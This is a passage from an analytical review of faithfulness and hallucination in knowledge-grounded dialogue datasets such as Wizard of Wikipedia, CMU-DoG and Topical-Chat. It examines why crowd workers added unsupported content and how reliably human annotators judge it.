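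For training, though, there is a case for the audit's narrow standard. The GPT-2 model in the audit received only the selected sentence and the conversation, not the rest of the text on the writer's screen. When a reply in the training data uses a fact from another sentence on that screen, it is an example of adding information that is not in the model's input, even though the writer had a source for it.

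### A category for unclear cases

Even with the right source text, judges may disagree about how much background knowledge to assume in a reader. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, criticise AIS because its "generic hearer" stands in for real judges with different backgrounds. Rashkin and colleagues had acknowledged the problem themselves but still asked judges for a yes or a no. Ding and colleagues instead give unclear cases separate labels. They tested the scheme on summaries rather than dialogue, using 2,044 sentences that language models had written about news articles and other documents.

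Their definitions use the same logical consequence as FaithDial's. Let *D* be the source, *s* a sentence in the summary and *E* knowledge about the outside world. The sentence is "Out-Dependent" if

*D* ⊭ *s*, but *D* ∪ *E* ⊨ *s*

which means that the source alone does not imply the sentence, but the source and outside knowledge together do. In one example, the source is about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, who received his sixth green jacket in 1986. The summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would find this fully supported, but the source does not explain that the jacket goes to the winner of the Masters.

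| Label | Meaning | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | The source implies the sentence and states each part of it in equivalent words | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | The source implies the sentence without stating all of it | 13% |
| Fabricated | Neither the source nor outside knowledge supports the sentence | 12% |
| Contradicting | The source implies that the sentence is false | About 3% |
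| Out-Dependent | The sentence follows only with outside knowledge | 9% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings lead to different labels | Under 1% |

The few remaining sentences either contain no facts to check, as with an offer to explain more, or are ambiguous. One ambiguous sentence says that a Chinese factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". This is accurate if the date refers to the protests, but unsupported if it refers to the move.

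The unclear cases matter most for models that make few clear errors. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, and another 16% were Out-Dependent or ambiguous. A strict judge who counted the second group as errors would report an error rate of 22%, more than three times the rate from a lenient judge who accepted it. Two graduate students annotated the sentences, and a second person reviewed each label, so these percentages don't measure how often two people working separately would choose the same category.

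The new categories were hard for automatic judges to recognise. The best judge, GPT-5 with access to retrieved web pages, reached a balanced accuracy of 83.6% at separating clearly faithful from clearly unfaithful sentences. But all the general-purpose language models tested misclassified most Out-Dependent sentences, usually as faithful. The retrieval results somewhat overstate performance, because the searchable pages were those the annotators had saved while labelling.

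In dialogue, the Out-Dependent label would cover more than the background knowledge needed to understand the source. Under the formal definition, it applies to any true statement about the world that the source does not already imply, because outside knowledge alone implies it. Examples would include the title of Bob Ross's programme and Justin Timberlake's part in *The Social Network*. The label would thus separate true additions from false ones, which the audit deliberately does not do. Opinions and personal stories would not qualify, however. Neither the source nor general knowledge implies that a particular writer loves surfing, so Ding and colleagues would have to class that claim as fabricated.

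## Why do workers write replies the source does not support?

Dziri and colleagues suggest at the start of their audit that workers with only a "loose incentive" to stay with the source may ignore it, rely on personal knowledge or sometimes play a fictional character. They inferred this from the finished conversations. They did not vary the incentives to see whether the replies changed, or ask the workers what they were doing. But the researchers who built the three benchmarks described their instructions and checks, which show how much reason workers had to be faithful.

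### Instructions and checks

| | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text available to the writer | About 61 sentences from several Wikipedia articles | Up to four sections about a film, or nothing for one speaker in 2,128 conversations | Wikipedia introductions and fun facts, usually with a news article |
| Outside knowledge | Possible, by clicking "no sentence used" | Forbidden | Allowed, as "Personal Knowledge" |
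| Minimum length | 4 or 5 turns per speaker | 12 turns | 20 turns |
| Reported quality control | A rating by the partner | A word-overlap score, calculated afterwards | Screening of workers, manual and automated checks, bonuses |

None of the three teams reports its base pay or describes checking whether the source supported the replies. Only the Topical-Chat team reports rejecting conversations.

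In Wizard of Wikipedia, Dinan and colleagues asked the workers playing wizards to imagine that they had just met someone curious and were eager to discuss a topic. Wizards were to inform this person without simply parroting the text, and to make the knowledge fun and engaging if possible. In one conversation from a copy of the data on Hugging Face, the wizard opens by calling science fiction "an amazing genre" and its themes "such interesting concepts". The source sentence the wizard selected lists the themes but expresses no enthusiasm for them. The apprentice, who rated the wizard at the end of the conversation, gave a score of 5 out of 5.

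Wizards could also skip the source, and did so in 6.2% of their turns, but this explains little of the hallucination found in the audit. The auditors meant to exclude these replies but may have missed some. They count 82,722 training replies with a selected source, whereas Lotfi, De Bruyn and colleagues (2023) count only 77,523 in *Follow the Knowledge*. Even if the other 5,199 were all written without a source and all hallucinated, removing them would lower the audit's figure only from 62% to about 59%.

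For CMU-DoG, Zhou and colleagues set the strictest rule: "You cannot use information you personally know that is not included there." Their other instructions made this rule hard to follow. If only one worker had the document, that worker had to persuade the other to watch or avoid the film. If both had it, they had to imagine they had just watched the film and show whether they liked it. Workers who had never seen the film had to make up a reaction, which the audit would count as a hallucination unless the document supported it.

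Some workers tried to follow the rule. In a sample conversation about *Inception*, one speaker asks how long the film is, whether it won awards and how much it earned. The worker with the document answers that it doesn't give these details, and admits not having seen the film. But even this worker departs from the document once, to mention loving the Dark Knight films.

The minimum length gave workers a reason to keep talking after they ran out of things to say about the source. Near the end of a sample conversation about *The Shape of Water*, two workers imagine soaking in the pool from the film and agree that it would make a great tourist attraction. One of them then asks, "Haven't we completed the amount of discussion needed yet?"

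Zhou and colleagues used BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, to compare each conversation with the document. They rated 1,443 of the 4,112 conversations as low quality for having so little overlap, but still used them to train and test models. BLEU is also a poor measure of support, because it can give a high score to a reply that copies a line of the plot and adds an invented award, and a low score to a faithful paraphrase.

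Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, who built Topical-Chat, did the most screening. They admitted only workers with at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. They also reviewed conversations by hand, ran automated checks against quality thresholds, and paid bonuses for exceptionally good work. They do not define the quality metrics, so faithfulness may or may not have been among them. They asked workers to have a "naturally coherent and engaging" conversation grounded in the reading set, but the rules also allowed workers to tick "Personal Knowledge".

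### How well does the explanation fit?

The auditors seem right that workers had little incentive to stick to the source. Wizards had to please a partner who could not check their claims. In CMU-DoG, workers answered a survey after each conversation about whether the other user was responding actively and whether the conversation went smoothly, but not about whether anyone had kept to the document.

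A rule against outside knowledge was apparently not enough to prevent hallucinations. The audit found about as many hallucinations in CMU-DoG, which had such a rule, as in Topical-Chat, which allowed personal knowledge. The rule may have done little because nobody enforced it. Or it may have helped, but the instructions to persuade and to react to the film cancelled out the benefit.

The suggestion that workers ignored the source altogether fits Wizard of Wikipedia less well. Dinan and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much the speakers' wording overlapped with the opening of the Wikipedia article on their topic. Wizards scored about 43, apprentices about 23, and people who chatted about a topic without access to Wikipedia about 11. That last group did not play the wizard's role, so access to the text may not explain the whole difference between them and the wizards. Still,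 the wizards clearly used what they read. They mostly added to the source rather than ignoring it, which agrees with the audit's finding that most hallucinated replies in this benchmark were only partly hallucinated.

Awkward questions from the partner can explain only some of these additions. Dinan and colleagues found that apprentices asked questions in 13.9% of their messages. Even if every reply to a question had been hallucinated, those replies would account for less than a quarter of the audit's 62%, so wizards added most of the unsupported content without being asked a question.

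Whether workers invent a character is the hardest part of the explanation to check. In one conversation, a wizard tells a lifeguard that lifeguards in some places also help with mountain rescues, a fact from the source. The lifeguard asks how the wizard knows so much. The wizard has a Wikipedia article on the screen but claims to have "just been around beaches" and to have always admired lifeguards. A judge can see that the source does not support this answer, but not whether the worker invented it to keep up the role or was telling the truth.

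The researchers did not give wizards characters to play. They derived the topics from an earlier collection of invented personas, with lines such as "I love watching Game of Thrones", and the published data list a matching persona beside each conversation. But Dinan and colleagues note on the benchmark's project page that they did not use these personas when collecting the dialogues. A wizard who professed a love of surfing was therefore either speaking sincerely or had made up a character without being told to. The topics may have encouraged such remarks, since a subject that began as somebody's hobby or favourite programme invites people to talk about their own tastes.

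### Do longer sources lead to more invention?

Another possible explanation is that workers skim long sources and fill the gaps themselves. In the audit, sources averaged 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU-DoG and 300 in Topical-Chat. The rates of full hallucination were 19.7%, 61.4% and 46.8% respectively, so they did not rise steadily with source length. The totals that include partial hallucinations hardly differ across the three datasets. Even a steady rise would have been weak evidence, because three unrelated figures have a one in six chance of falling in that order.

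The CMU-DoG figure may also be too high for a fair comparison. In just over half of its conversations, one speaker had no document. If those conversations were as long as the others and both speakers wrote equally often, about 26% of all messages came from people who could not see the source. The auditors do not mention excluding these messages, and their 105,732 grounded replies make up 81% of the collection's 130,000 messages, more than the 74% that would remain without them. If the sample included all such messages and every one was a full hallucination, the rate among workers who had the document would be about 48%, almost the same as in Topical-Chat. The true rate is probably between 48% and 61%, since some of the messages without a source would have been generic.

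A more basic problem is that these lengths do not measure how much the writers had to read. The 27 words for Wizard of Wikipedia cover only the one sentence the wizard selected. If the other sentences were about as long, the wizard had roughly 1,600 words to choose from, although most were hidden until the wizard clicked on an article's title. For CMU-DoG, *A Compare Aggregate Transformer for Understanding Document-grounded Dialogue* (2020) reports that the full document averages around 800 words. In Topical-Chat, the news article alone had 600 to 1,000 words. Wizard of Wikipedia may therefore have offered its writers the most text, yet it has the lowest share of full hallucinations.

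Topical-Chat could provide a better test. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation to one of four arrangements of the reading material. In two arrangements, both partners had the same Wikipedia introductions and the same number of fun facts, but only one of these arrangements included the news article. The training set has 2,259 conversations without the article and 2,486 with it. If long sources cause invention, judges who check replies from both groups against everything the writers could see should find more hallucinations in the group with the article. A longer source also gives a reply more chances to be supported, so a small effect could be hard to detect. The audit gives only one figure for all of Topical-Chat, so it does not show whether the two groups differ.

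### Following the order on the screen

Lotfi and colleagues suspected that workers often took an easy route by choosing whichever sentence came next on the screen. To test this on Wizard of Wikipedia, they wrote simple rules that predict the wizard's sentence from its position alone. The table shows how often each rule was right, in per cent, along with results for two trained models that use the text.

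| Method | Topics also in the training data | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Always the first sentence of the article on the main topic | 18.1 | 18.9 |
| The next sentence of that article at each turn | 24.0 | 24.6 |
| The sentence after the wizard's previous choice | 28.3 | 30.2 |
| The 2018 model by Dinan and colleagues, pretrained on other text | 25.5 | 22.9 |
| RoBERTa, a later language model | 28.6 | 26.6 |

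Moving on from the wizard's previous choice predicts the next one about as well as RoBERTa does on familiar topics, and better on new ones. Wizards' first choices were especially predictable, as 65% were the first sentence of an article, compared with about 10% expected by chance. In later turns, wizards chose the next sentence in an article 35% of the time, compared with about 19% by chance.

Topical-Chat has a similar but weaker pattern. Its factual material came in three numbered sections, each about a different person, place or thing, and workers tended to move from section 1 to section 3 as they chatted. In a straight-line fit by Lotfi and colleagues, the turn number explained about 19% of the variation in the position of the material workers used.

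These patterns do not necessarily show a lack of effort. The first sentence of a Wikipedia article usually defines the subject, so it is a sensible way to start a conversation, and later sentences tend to build on earlier ones. Lotfi and colleagues call it neither strange nor unexpected for people to follow the order of a document. Eric and colleagues found that about eight sentences suited a typical turn, so the next one was often as suitable as any other. Wizards did not take the next sentence about two-thirds of the time.

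Low effort is a more plausible explanation in Topical-Chat, because the section numbers were unrelated to the content of the news article. A worker had no obvious reason to discuss section 1 before section 2 except that it came first. Lotfi and colleagues also suspect that large pools of sentences, often more than 60 per turn, push workers towards a safe and convenient choice. But even a conscientious reader may start at the top of the page and mention interesting facts as they come up. Researchers could shuffle the sections for each worker and record reading times. If workers still followed the screen order, that would confirm that the layout influences them, and the reading times would help to separate skimming from careful reading.

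The order in which workers choose sentences explains little about why they add unsupported content, because a worker who copied an article line by line would still be faithful to it. The order would matter more if workers clicked on the next sentence just to satisfy the interface and then wrote whatever they liked. Lotfi and colleagues cite an earlier test that makes it unlikely that this generally happened in Wizard of Wikipedia. People who saw only the conversation so far guessed the wizard's chosen sentence 17.1% of the time, but those who also saw the reply identified it 83.7% of the time. Most replies therefore contain recognisable traces of the chosen sentence, even if the wizard also added other material.

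### The contrast with FaithDial

For FaithDial, Dziri and colleagues told workers to keep to the source and checked their work, and most of the rewritten replies were faithful. This suggests that workers can do better, as we would expect if loose incentives had caused the original problem. But the comparison is not a controlled test of incentives, because several other things changed at the same time.

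FaithDial's biggest change was to the task, which had workers edit finished conversations. No partner was waiting for an answer, they had no minimum number of turns to fill, and they could fix many replies by deleting the unsupported part. They also wrote as a bot, so they had no reason to invent a hobby or a childhood. The wizards who wrote the original conversations had to think of something to say, keep a stranger entertained and choose from dozens of sentences during a live chat.

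The workers and the material were different too. FaithDial's workers were trained much like the audit's crowd judges, who had to pass a test and then received feedback on their mistakes. Good results could therefore come from selecting careful people, or from teaching them through feedback, as much as from a stronger incentive. The researchers also left out conversations based on personal knowledge, so the remaining material was easier to repair.

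To separate these causes, researchers would need to recruit one group of workers for live chat and randomly give them the original instructions, those instructions plus a rule to keep to the source, or that rule plus feedback on each unsupported claim. If the rule alone made little difference but the feedback did, that would support the auditors' view that workers had too little reason to be faithful. If hallucinations remained common even with feedback, the demands of live conversation would be a more likely cause.

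## How well do crowd workers judge faithfulness?

Untrained crowd workers often disagree about whether a source supports a reply, while trained judges mostly agree. Researchers seldom have correct answers to compare the labels with, so they assess both groups mainly by how much their members agree. This measure is imperfect because judges can agree and all be wrong.

Santhanam and colleagues found the sharpest contrast between crowd workers and in-house annotators. They asked Mechanical Turk workers, and then three in-house annotators, the same questions about chatbot replies. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.2 among the workers and at least 0.8 among the in-house annotators.

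### The same questions for two groups

For the first round, Santhanam and colleagues generated 3,600 replies to 100 conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. They used four sizes of GPT-2, three methods of choosing words, and three ways of choosing the source sentence. The source sentence was either the one the human wizard had picked or the top result from one of two search systems, which sometimes returned something irrelevant.

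Three workers judged each reply. In the first stage, they screened out replies that were inappropriate or needed no checking. In the second stage, they compared the remaining 1,869 replies with the source, rated each one's accuracy, and marked whether it contained made-up information.

A reply can count as accurate and still contain made-up information. In one example, the source lists Novak Djokovic among the "Big Four" of men's tennis. In the reply, the speaker likes Djokovic and adds that he has played among the world's top ten singles players. Santhanam and colleagues mark the reply as accurate, but also hallucinated because the source doesn't mention a top ten.

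The workers' alpha was 0.15 for accuracy and 0.21 for made-up information. Partly because these figures were so low, the researchers ran a second round with the in-house annotators. This time, the researchers generated 1,000 replies with the smallest GPT-2 model and always used the wizard's own sentence as the source. After the same filtering, 584 replies remained, and alpha was 0.80 for accuracy and 0.86 for made-up information.

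The gap probably reflects a real difference between the judges. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023), a study of how to measure annotation reliability, lists a subjective task, unsuitable guidelines and unqualified raters among the possible causes of a low alpha. The in-house annotators agreed closely on the same questions, so the task and the guidelines are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Imbalanced labels can also lower alpha, but the two sets were about equally imbalanced. The combined labels marked 13.4% of replies as inconsistent with the source in the first round and 14.0% in the second.

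Some of the gap may still come from differences in the replies each group judged. Many replies in the first round had poorly matched sources, and Santhanam and colleagues note that consistency is much harder to judge when a reply doesn't suit the conversation. Each group also did its own filtering, so if the workers were careless in the first stage, they would have passed opinions and vague remarks on to the second, where such replies are hard to label. Separating these effects would require both groups to judge the same replies.

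The workers' labels still carried some information. In the pooled published results for each setting, the majority of workers saw made-up information in about 13% of replies when the source was the wizard's own sentence, and in 24% and 30% when it came from the two search systems. With the wizard's sentence, the share fell from about 19% for the smallest model to 6% for the largest. Both patterns are plausible, and random answers would not have produced them. Judges who are unreliable on single replies can still reveal differences between large groups of replies, because many of their errors cancel out.

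### Agreement in other projects

The table compares these two rounds with the 2022 audit of human-written replies and with the later version of BEGIN, the benchmark of model-generated replies.

| Judges | Judges per reply | Replies | Categories | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open crowd, Santhanam and colleagues | 3 | 1,869 from models | Three levels of accuracy; made-up information, yes or no | Alpha 0.15; 0.21 |
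| In-house annotators, Santhanam and colleagues | 3 | 584 from a model | The same | Alpha 0.80; 0.86 |
| Trained crowd, Dziri and colleagues (audit) | 3 | 500 | Five | Kappa 0.75 |
| Linguistics students, Dziri and colleagues (audit) | 2 | 200 human-written replies per dataset | Five | Kappa 0.89 for Wizard of Wikipedia, 0.85 for CMU-DoG, 0.83 for Topical-Chat |
| Trained annotators, Dziri and colleagues (BEGIN) | 3 | 12,288 from models | Three | Alpha 0.7 |

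Agreement among open-crowd workers is very low. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), a study of label errors, found a kappa of only 0.07 among Mechanical Turk workers with minimal qualifications. For comparison, *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) reports agreement from 0.09 to 0.94 in a selection of public datasets. All the trained groups agreed far more than the Mechanical Turk workers, but the ranking among the trained groups means little.

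The annotators judged different kinds of reply. A model's reply claiming that a sweet-shop chain dates from the late 1800s, when the source contains nothing about its age, is probably easier to classify than a human reply that adds a personal remark to a sentence from Wikipedia.

The categories also differ. In a pilot for BEGIN, Dziri and colleagues tried to separate hallucinations, contradictions and off-topic replies, but found the boundaries hard to define and merged all three into one class. Annotators could then no longer disagree about which of the three applied. The audit's scheme separates full from partial hallucination, so two judges who both notice unsupported content can still choose different labels.

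The share of hallucinated replies affects the figures too. Suppose a share *h* of the replies is hallucinated, and each judge flags a share *d* of the hallucinated replies and a share *f* of the acceptable ones. Each judge then flags *q* = *hd* + (1 − *h*)*f* of all replies. If the judges make their mistakes independently, the expected kappa between two of them is

κ = *h*(1 − *h*)(*d* − *f*)² / (*q*(1 − *q*))

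Two judges who each catch 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flag 10% of acceptable replies would have a kappa of 0.64 if half the replies were hallucinated, but only 0.46 if 14% were. The students marked 62% of the Wizard of Wikipedia replies as hallucinated, and BEGIN's annotators put 70% of replies in the unsupported class. Santhanam and colleagues' in-house annotators therefore reached their high figures on data where a high kappa is harder to achieve.

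Finally, feedback teaches judges to answer alike. BEGIN's annotators did two practice batches of about 100 replies, which the researchers graded by hand and returned with explanations of any misconceptions. The audit's crowd workers received corrections by email, and those who kept making mistakes lost access to the task. A high kappa after such training partly measures how well the judges learned the researchers' reading of the rules. That agreement is useful if the reading is sound, but it doesn't show that other people would interpret the rules the same way.

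Three workers labeled the same replies only in a side task of the audit, and the 4,000 labels in the main count seem to have come from one worker each. The audit's kappa of 0.75 therefore describes the reliability of a single worker's label, with no majority vote to correct mistakes.

### What low agreement does to a majority label

Benchmark builders often collect several judgments per reply and combine them. This helps, as Wong and Paritosh (2022) point out in *k-Rater Reliability*, because a combined rating is more reliable than an individual one. For averages of numerical ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the improvement. If *r* is the reliability of a single rating, the reliability of the average of *k* ratings is

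*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In the main example, where people rated word pairs for similarity, reliability was 0.59 for a single rating and 0.95 for the average of 13 ratings.

Santhanam and colleagues averaged three workers' answers about accuracy, so the formula gives a rough estimate of their scores' reliability. With *r* = 0.15 and *k* = 3, the predicted reliability is 0.35. Reaching 0.80 would take about 23 workers per reply, and even that assumes the workers' errors are independent, since averaging cannot remove a mistake they all make.

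The researchers took a majority vote on the question about made-up information, and Wong and Paritosh know of no coefficient for the reliability of majority votes on yes-or-no labels. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 replies are hallucinated, and three judges label each reply. The "hasty" judges catch many hallucinations but also raise many false alarms, while the "trusting" judges seldom flag anything. Both groups have the same kappa as the open crowd, by the formula given earlier.

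| | Hasty judges | Trusting judges |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations that one judge flags | 65% | 34% |
| Acceptable replies that one judge flags | 15% | 2% |
| Kappa between two judges | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations the majority catches, out of 200 | 144 | 54 |
| Acceptable replies the majority flags, out of 800 | 49 | 1 |

When judges are hasty, the vote is more accurate than the individual labels. It also closely matches the overall hallucination rate, flagging 193 replies when 200 are hallucinated. But a quarter of the flagged replies are acceptable, and the vote misses 56 hallucinations. These labels are good enough for estimating how often the model hallucinates, but an automatic detector tested against them would be penalised for many correct answers.

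Trusting judges mainly err by missing hallucinations, and voting makes this worse. Each judge misses 66% of the hallucinations, while a majority vote of three misses 73%, because at least two judges have to notice the same one. Agreement is equally low in both groups of judges, so one cannot tell from a kappa of 0.21 which kind of error a dataset contains.

A real dataset from another task shows that majority voting can discard many correct answers. *NoiseBench* (2024) uses labels from 47 crowd workers who marked names in about 400 news articles. Simple majority voting left 36.6% of the labels wrong, but a perfect method of combining the same workers' answers would have left only 15.3% wrong.

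### How high agreement can hide a shared mistake

The formula for kappa assumes that judges make their mistakes independently. If they share a misunderstanding, they make the same mistakes, which raises agreement. For example, three judges will agree on every reply that contains "That's great!" whether they all treat it as an unsupported opinion or all treat it as mere politeness.

Something like this must have happened in the audit, where the crowd workers flagged far more replies than the students did, although the members of each group agreed well with one another. Judged by a single standard, at least one group was making many errors in the same direction, which can't be detected from either group's kappa.

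The same caution applies to the human accuracy figure in the BEGIN paper. Its table of automatic classifiers includes a "human" row with a precision of 96.4%, far above the best classifier. Dziri and colleagues calculated this number by comparing individual annotations with the majority vote of the annotators, so each annotator helped set the standard they were measured against. They also dropped replies on which all three annotators chose different categories. Under these rules, annotators who picked one of the three categories at random would still match the majority 71% of the time. The 96.4% is well above that, so the annotators were clearly consistent, but a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

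*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) offers direct evidence that annotators can miss the same errors. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers looked for factual errors in chatbot answers to health questions. Of the 1,741 passages that at least two people judged, the annotators agreed unanimously on 1,339, and found no error in all but 6 of those.

Cecil and Freedman then had the language model GPT-5 look for errors as well. It flagged 389 passages in which no first-round annotator had seen a problem. Medical experts who reviewed the disputed passages rejected only 62 of all the model's flags, so they must have confirmed at least 327 of those 389. The experts had read the model's comments, which may have swayed some of them. Even so, the first round missed many errors, and more votes from the same kind of annotator would probably not have uncovered most of them.

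### Comparisons with expert answers

To measure how often crowd workers are wrong, researchers need expert labels for the same replies. They also need to count missed hallucinations and false alarms separately, because the two errors distort a benchmark differently. No published study seems to have done this for crowd workers judging knowledge-grounded dialogue. Rashkin and colleagues compared trained annotators with an expert consensus, but on only 50 conversational answers.

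*Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023) is the closest study of dialogue. It used 1,634 chatbot replies, each labelled twice for nine kinds of behaviour by crowd workers who had trained on three sample conversations. One behaviour was "incorrect fact", which covers hallucinated or inaccurate encyclopedic knowledge. The study calculated separate scores for replies with and without each behaviour. But nobody settled the disagreements between the two sets of labels, so a mismatch could mean that one worker missed the behaviour or that the other reported it wrongly. The workers were also judging whether replies were factually correct, rather than whether a given source supported them.

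Outside grounded dialogue, crowd workers tend to be too generous. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked workers on Prolific to mark errors in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. One error type was misrepresenting information in the request, which is close to unfaithfulness. The researchers labelled 300 examples of each error type themselves and found that the workers reported too few factual errors and misrepresentations. The workers were not obviously careless. In a similar task in the same study, they rated deliberately mismatched texts lower over 97% of the time, and their agreement on factual errors was fairly good (0.64 on Gwet's AC₁). But the study compares overall error rates, so the workers could also have reported some errors that weren't there, though fewer than they missed.

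In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowd workers rated short answers with several major factual errors almost as accurate as short correct ones, while experts were better at spotting the errors. Crowd workers were also more positive than experts in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), which studies conversations but measures empathy rather than faithfulness. The median kappa between the two groups was 0.33.

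Only Cecil and Freedman clearly separate false flags from missed errors. Measured against labels that included the medical experts' decisions, 87% of first-round annotators' flags were correct, but each annotator found only 21% of the errors present. Fact-checkers recruited through Prolific had similar results, with 75% of their flags correct and 20% of the errors found. These annotators therefore resembled the trusting judges in the invented example. Their alpha was 0.15, the same as the open crowd's for accuracy.

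The 21% figure is uncertain. Experts reviewed only passages that there was already some reason to doubt, so errors that everyone missed, including GPT-5, still count as correct text. If there are many such errors, annotators found less than 21% of the total. On the other hand, the experts may have confirmed errors too readily after reading a persuasive comment. When two experts reviewed the same passage, they agreed 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.05 because they labelled nearly everything an error.

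Judging a grounded reply should be easier than this, since the source is often a single sentence and the judge needs no medical knowledge. The audit's trained workers, whose instructions warned them to look for extra information, flagged more replies than the linguistics students did, so crowd judges of dialogue are not always too lenient. Untrained workers without such a warning may well produce more misses than false alarms, but agreement figures alone cannot show whether they do.

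## Why do judges miss unsupported content?

Judges may miss unsupported content because careful checking earns them nothing extra, because their attention lapses, or because a reply sounds right and is mostly correct. Researchers have tested these explanations almost entirely on other tasks, such as proofreading, classifying images of blood cells and rating summaries. Their experiments show how people miss small errors in general, but not how much each cause matters in grounded dialogue.

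### Pay and effort

Crowd workers usually earn the same for a careful label as for a hasty one if the requester accepts both. They may therefore satisfice, or settle for the first answer that seems good enough. For example, a judge might notice a few words from the source in a reply and mark it faithful without checking the rest.

Proofreading is a similar job because it also involves finding small errors in mostly acceptable text. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) added 20 spelling mistakes to articles of 500 to 700 words and offered 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers a base payment of 50 cents to look for them. They promised a random half of the workers that finding a single mistake would be enough to get paid. Among workers who were not offered a bonus, those given this promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average. Ho and colleagues infer that workers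 normally take some care because they fear that the requester will reject their work.

More money also helped. Without the promise, workers with no bonus found 1.3 fewer mistakes on average than workers who could earn an extra dollar by finding 75% of the mistakes that others found. Workers who got the extra dollar unconditionally did as well as those who had to earn it.

Ho and colleagues explain these results with a model in which a worker chooses the quality of work, *q*, that gives the highest value of

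*U*(*q*) = *p* × Pr(base | *q*) + *b* × Pr(bonus | *q*) − *c*(*q*)

Here *p* is the base payment, *b* is the bonus and *c*(*q*) is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own estimates of the chance of receiving each payment for work of quality *q*. Once a worker is sure of the base payment, better work can't make it more likely, so without a bonus, extra care only raises *c*(*q*). Judges of faithfulness are often in nearly this position, because a requester who has no correct labels can't easily tell careful work from careless work.

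Workers can satisfice without stopping early. In a follow-up experiment, one group earned the bonus for finding 5 mistakes, and a second group earned it for finding 25% of the mistakes that other workers found, a target that could never exceed 5. The second group found 1.9 more mistakes on average, perhaps because they didn't know how many were enough. Both groups read equally far into the article, so the first group may have read less closely.

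Bonuses improved results when workers had to spot differences between pairs of images, but not clearly when they transcribed handwriting or accented speech. Workers who spent more time on transcription did no better, so extra effort could do little to improve their results. Very small bonuses had little effect even on proofreading. Checking a reply is probably more like proofreading than transcription, since a second look can reveal an unsupported detail.

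The study closest to faithfulness judging offered workers a bonus for passing two attention checks, but only 24% passed. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) recruited 124 workers on Prolific to mark errors in short hotel advertisements that a language model had written from longer descriptions. Workers earned £8 an hour, and the bonus added £4.60 an hour. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the study doesn't show whether even fewer would have passed without it.

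Trying harder also helps little if workers don't know what counts as an error. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) randomly gave 307 image annotators clear rules, incomplete rules or vague standards, and offered some a £3 bonus for accuracy on top of their £4.50 pay. Annotators with clear rules were 14% more accurate than those with vague standards, while the bonus added only about 3%. Dialogue judges face similar uncertainty when they decide whether "That's great!" is an unsupported opinion, and higher pay won't resolve it.

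### Attention and rare errors

Some workers barely read the task. In a study for *RoFT* (2020), a tool for testing whether people can spot machine-written text, the researchers gave 200 Mechanical Turk workers some items that stated which answer to select. About 25% of the workers still failed.

The hotel study's checks were harder because workers had to find an error themselves. In one check, the hotel was in Dubai, but the advertisement described views across the Hudson River. Workers could also fail such a check because they had misunderstood how to mark errors. In an earlier set of hotel annotations, workers only had to choose a category and pass a single check, and about two-thirds of the judgments came from workers who passed.

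The most common fault of the crowdworkers on the hotel task, however, was marking too many errors. When experts from the hotel-search company reviewed 60 of the marked passages, they found no error in 32. The problem was worse for longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find information in the description assumed it wasn't there, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the browser's search function.

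Judges who hurry can miss unsupported content if they skim the reply, or flag supported content if they skim the source. Skimming the source should be less of a problem in Wizard of Wikipedia than in Topical-Chat, where the sources are much longer.

Attention checks catch only some careless judges. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) points out that workers can easily recognize many of these checks, so they can pass them and still do the actual task badly. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how researchers use people to evaluate long machine-written texts, found that only 6% of papers filtered their data with attention checks or similar methods, and only 22% described any procedure for ensuring the quality of annotations.

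Even conscientious judges get tired. In the laboratory study *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), annotators began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for fatigue in runs of identical labels. For three annotators, the average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 in later batches. The rise was consistent for only two of them, and a change in the mix of texts could also produce longer runs. But the longest runs became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply, as one would expect if the annotators had stopped thinking about each text. Fatigue is probably a greater risk for trained judges, who may label hundreds of replies, than for crowd workers who label only ten.

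People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport baggage screeners, and that researchers have found it hard to reduce.

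Adding more judges may not solve this problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and majority votes of seven students missed slightly more. The invented "trusting" judges in the previous section had the same problem, because when each judge misses more than half of the errors, a majority vote usually misses even more.

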